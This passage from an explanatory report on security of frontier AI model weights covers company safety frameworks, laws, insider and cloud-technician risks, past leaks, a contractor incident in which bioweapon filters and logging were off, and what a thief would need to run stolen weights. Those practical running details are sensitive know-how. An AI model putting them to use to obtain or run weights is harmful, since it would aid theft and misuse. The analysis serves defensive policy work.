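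In its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, Anthropic considers it plausible that its own models will reach that point as soon as early 2027. By 1 January 2027, it aims to have central records of all critical development work and to use AI to search them for suspicious behaviour. But its target for a broad improvement in security is 1 July 2027, which could be several months too late.

### Google DeepMind, OpenAI and the law

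Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) introduced a standard called Security Level 2+ for models that people could misuse to cause severe harm. According to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, this means RAND's level 2 plus measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. Google DeepMind thus includes insiders, while Anthropic excludes the most privileged ones. However, promising measures against insiders is weaker than promising to stop them. The analysis also points out that the framework relies on the company's own judgement, with little outside accountability.

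OpenAI's equivalent is its *Preparedness Framework*. Version 2, from April 2025, requires OpenAI to have security controls in place before it releases a model with "High" capability, and to have safeguards during development for a "Critical" one. These categories describe how dangerous a model could be, so they don't correspond to RAND's levels, which are based on who might try to steal it. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, lists version 2 among twelve such company policies.

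Anthropic and Google DeepMind both seem to be aiming for security somewhere between levels 2 and 3 on RAND's scale. Level 3 is meant to stop well-resourced terrorists and insiders. A terrorist group without inside help might well fail to steal weights from either company, but neither promises complete protection against a group with an insider's help.

Legal requirements are less detailed than RAND's recommendations. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required the largest frontier developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights from people inside and outside the company. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state, but a theft of weights counts as one only if it leads to death or injury. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), a proposal for new legislation, would count any unauthorised copying of a covered model's weights. That would be a considerable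 improvement, because others could be warned about a theft before anyone is hurt.

The European Union's AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity for the most capable general-purpose models and the buildings and machines that hold them. Companies that sign the accompanying code of practice must also specify which attackers they intend to stop, including insiders. The code requires a "state-of-the-art" safety framework that goes beyond best practice (METR, 2025). Neither the Act nor the code requires a particular RAND level, so a company and a regulator could disagree about how much protection is enough.

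### Technicians, cloud companies and AI agents

People outside a developer's own staff also work near its weights. Anthropic offers its main models through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, whose employees run the machines. If some of those employees have standing access to systems that process the weights, they would count as sophisticated insiders under Anthropic's definition, and its promise would not cover theft by them. They may include employees of Google and Microsoft, which compete with Anthropic.

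The cloud companies have good reason to prevent a theft, since they could lose many other customers. They also have more experience of guarding data centres than most AI developers do. A terrorist group might still find a technician easier to approach than a researcher, because there are many more technicians, they earn less, and the AI developer usually has no part in hiring them. But a technician who can enter a server room can't necessarily read the data on the servers, particularly if the disks are encrypted and somebody else controls the keys.

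Developers that build their own data centres have to provide this protection themselves. In October 2026 Anthropic added the physical security of data centres to its goals because it was building more of its own. It had also tested how its staff could work in environments cut off from the internet, but it focused on lost productivity and postponed the matching physical controls. Its plans for monitoring insiders cover "both human and AI", because AI agents with login credentials now count as insiders.

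### Leaks, but no confirmed theft

According to the *International AI Safety Report*, nobody had publicly confirmed a theft of model weights by December 2025, and the best-known security incidents of 2026 haven't changed that. Cathedral's agents got into Anthropic's business systems, but Anthropic says they didn't get into its weights.

Anthropic's August 2026 report describes another incident, probably the one involving Mythos Preview. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), data-labelling contractors exploited a flaw to get a key and used models outside their assigned work. They took no weights either.

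However, by 2024 RAND knew of at least one permanent leak of a leading model's weights, and possibly a second. In early 2023 Meta shared its LLaMA model with approved researchers, and someone posted the weights online within days. In January 2024 a model from the French company Mistral appeared online, and Mistral's chief executive blamed an employee of a customer with early access. If he was right, the leak required no break-in at Mistral, because the company had already given the customer the file.

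The lack of confirmed thefts is stronger evidence that none has occurred if most thefts would become public. Suppose someone initially thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a leading model has been stolen. If 90 percent of such thefts became public, hearing of none would lower that estimate to about 2 percent. If only 30 percent did, the estimate would fall only to about 15 percent.

A hobbyist who stole a model would probably share it, as happened with LLaMA, so the absence of a known leak is good evidence that no hobbyist has taken one of today's leading closed models. A criminal gang might demand a ransom and keep quiet if the company paid. A terrorist group would have strong reason to hide a theft until it had used the model. States are the most secretive, and many of RAND's national security experts said that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew about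 never became public.

A developer may not know that its model weights were stolen, because it relies on its records to detect copying, and those records can have gaps. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic ran its contractors' conversations with its biological weapons filters switched off. The Next Web reports that the same setting switched off the logging of flagged conversations, so no reviewer saw them. Anthropic later found no clear misuse, but concluded that similar problems it didn't know about were now more likely. It learned about the contractors' stolen key from an outside tip.

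*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* notes that the company's after-the-fact checks on its own staff also did not yet cover all employees or all use of sensitive computer clusters. These gaps make the company's failure to find a theft weaker evidence that none occurred, though none of this suggests that anyone took the weights.

### Running a stolen model

RAND lists only two things that a thief who had the weights would still need: computing power for inference and the model's architecture, the plan of how its layers fit together. The thief might be able to work out the architecture from the structure of the weights. If the developer had encrypted the weights, the thief would also need the key.

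A moderately rich group could afford the hardware. The two servers in the earlier example cost less than a fiftieth of what Aum Shinrikyo spent on its nerve gas factory. Eight GB200s would also have enough memory, and renting them would cost about $2,600 a day at CoreWeave's list price. Either setup could run a few dozen agents at once if the model used memory as efficiently as GLM 5.3 does, whereas a leading developer could run millions.

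Getting the model to work could be harder than RAND's short list suggests. The developer may have written its software for chips that the group doesn't have, such as Google's TPUs. The group would then have to adapt public software to a model design it had never seen, without asking for help in any forum. It would also lack the developer's tools for letting the model browse, write programs and carry out long tasks, though it could use free ones.

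A good engineer could probably solve these problems in days or weeks, but an armed group without one might never get the model to give sensible answers. An insider who had worked with the model could also explain how to run it, unlike a hacker who had only copied the weights.
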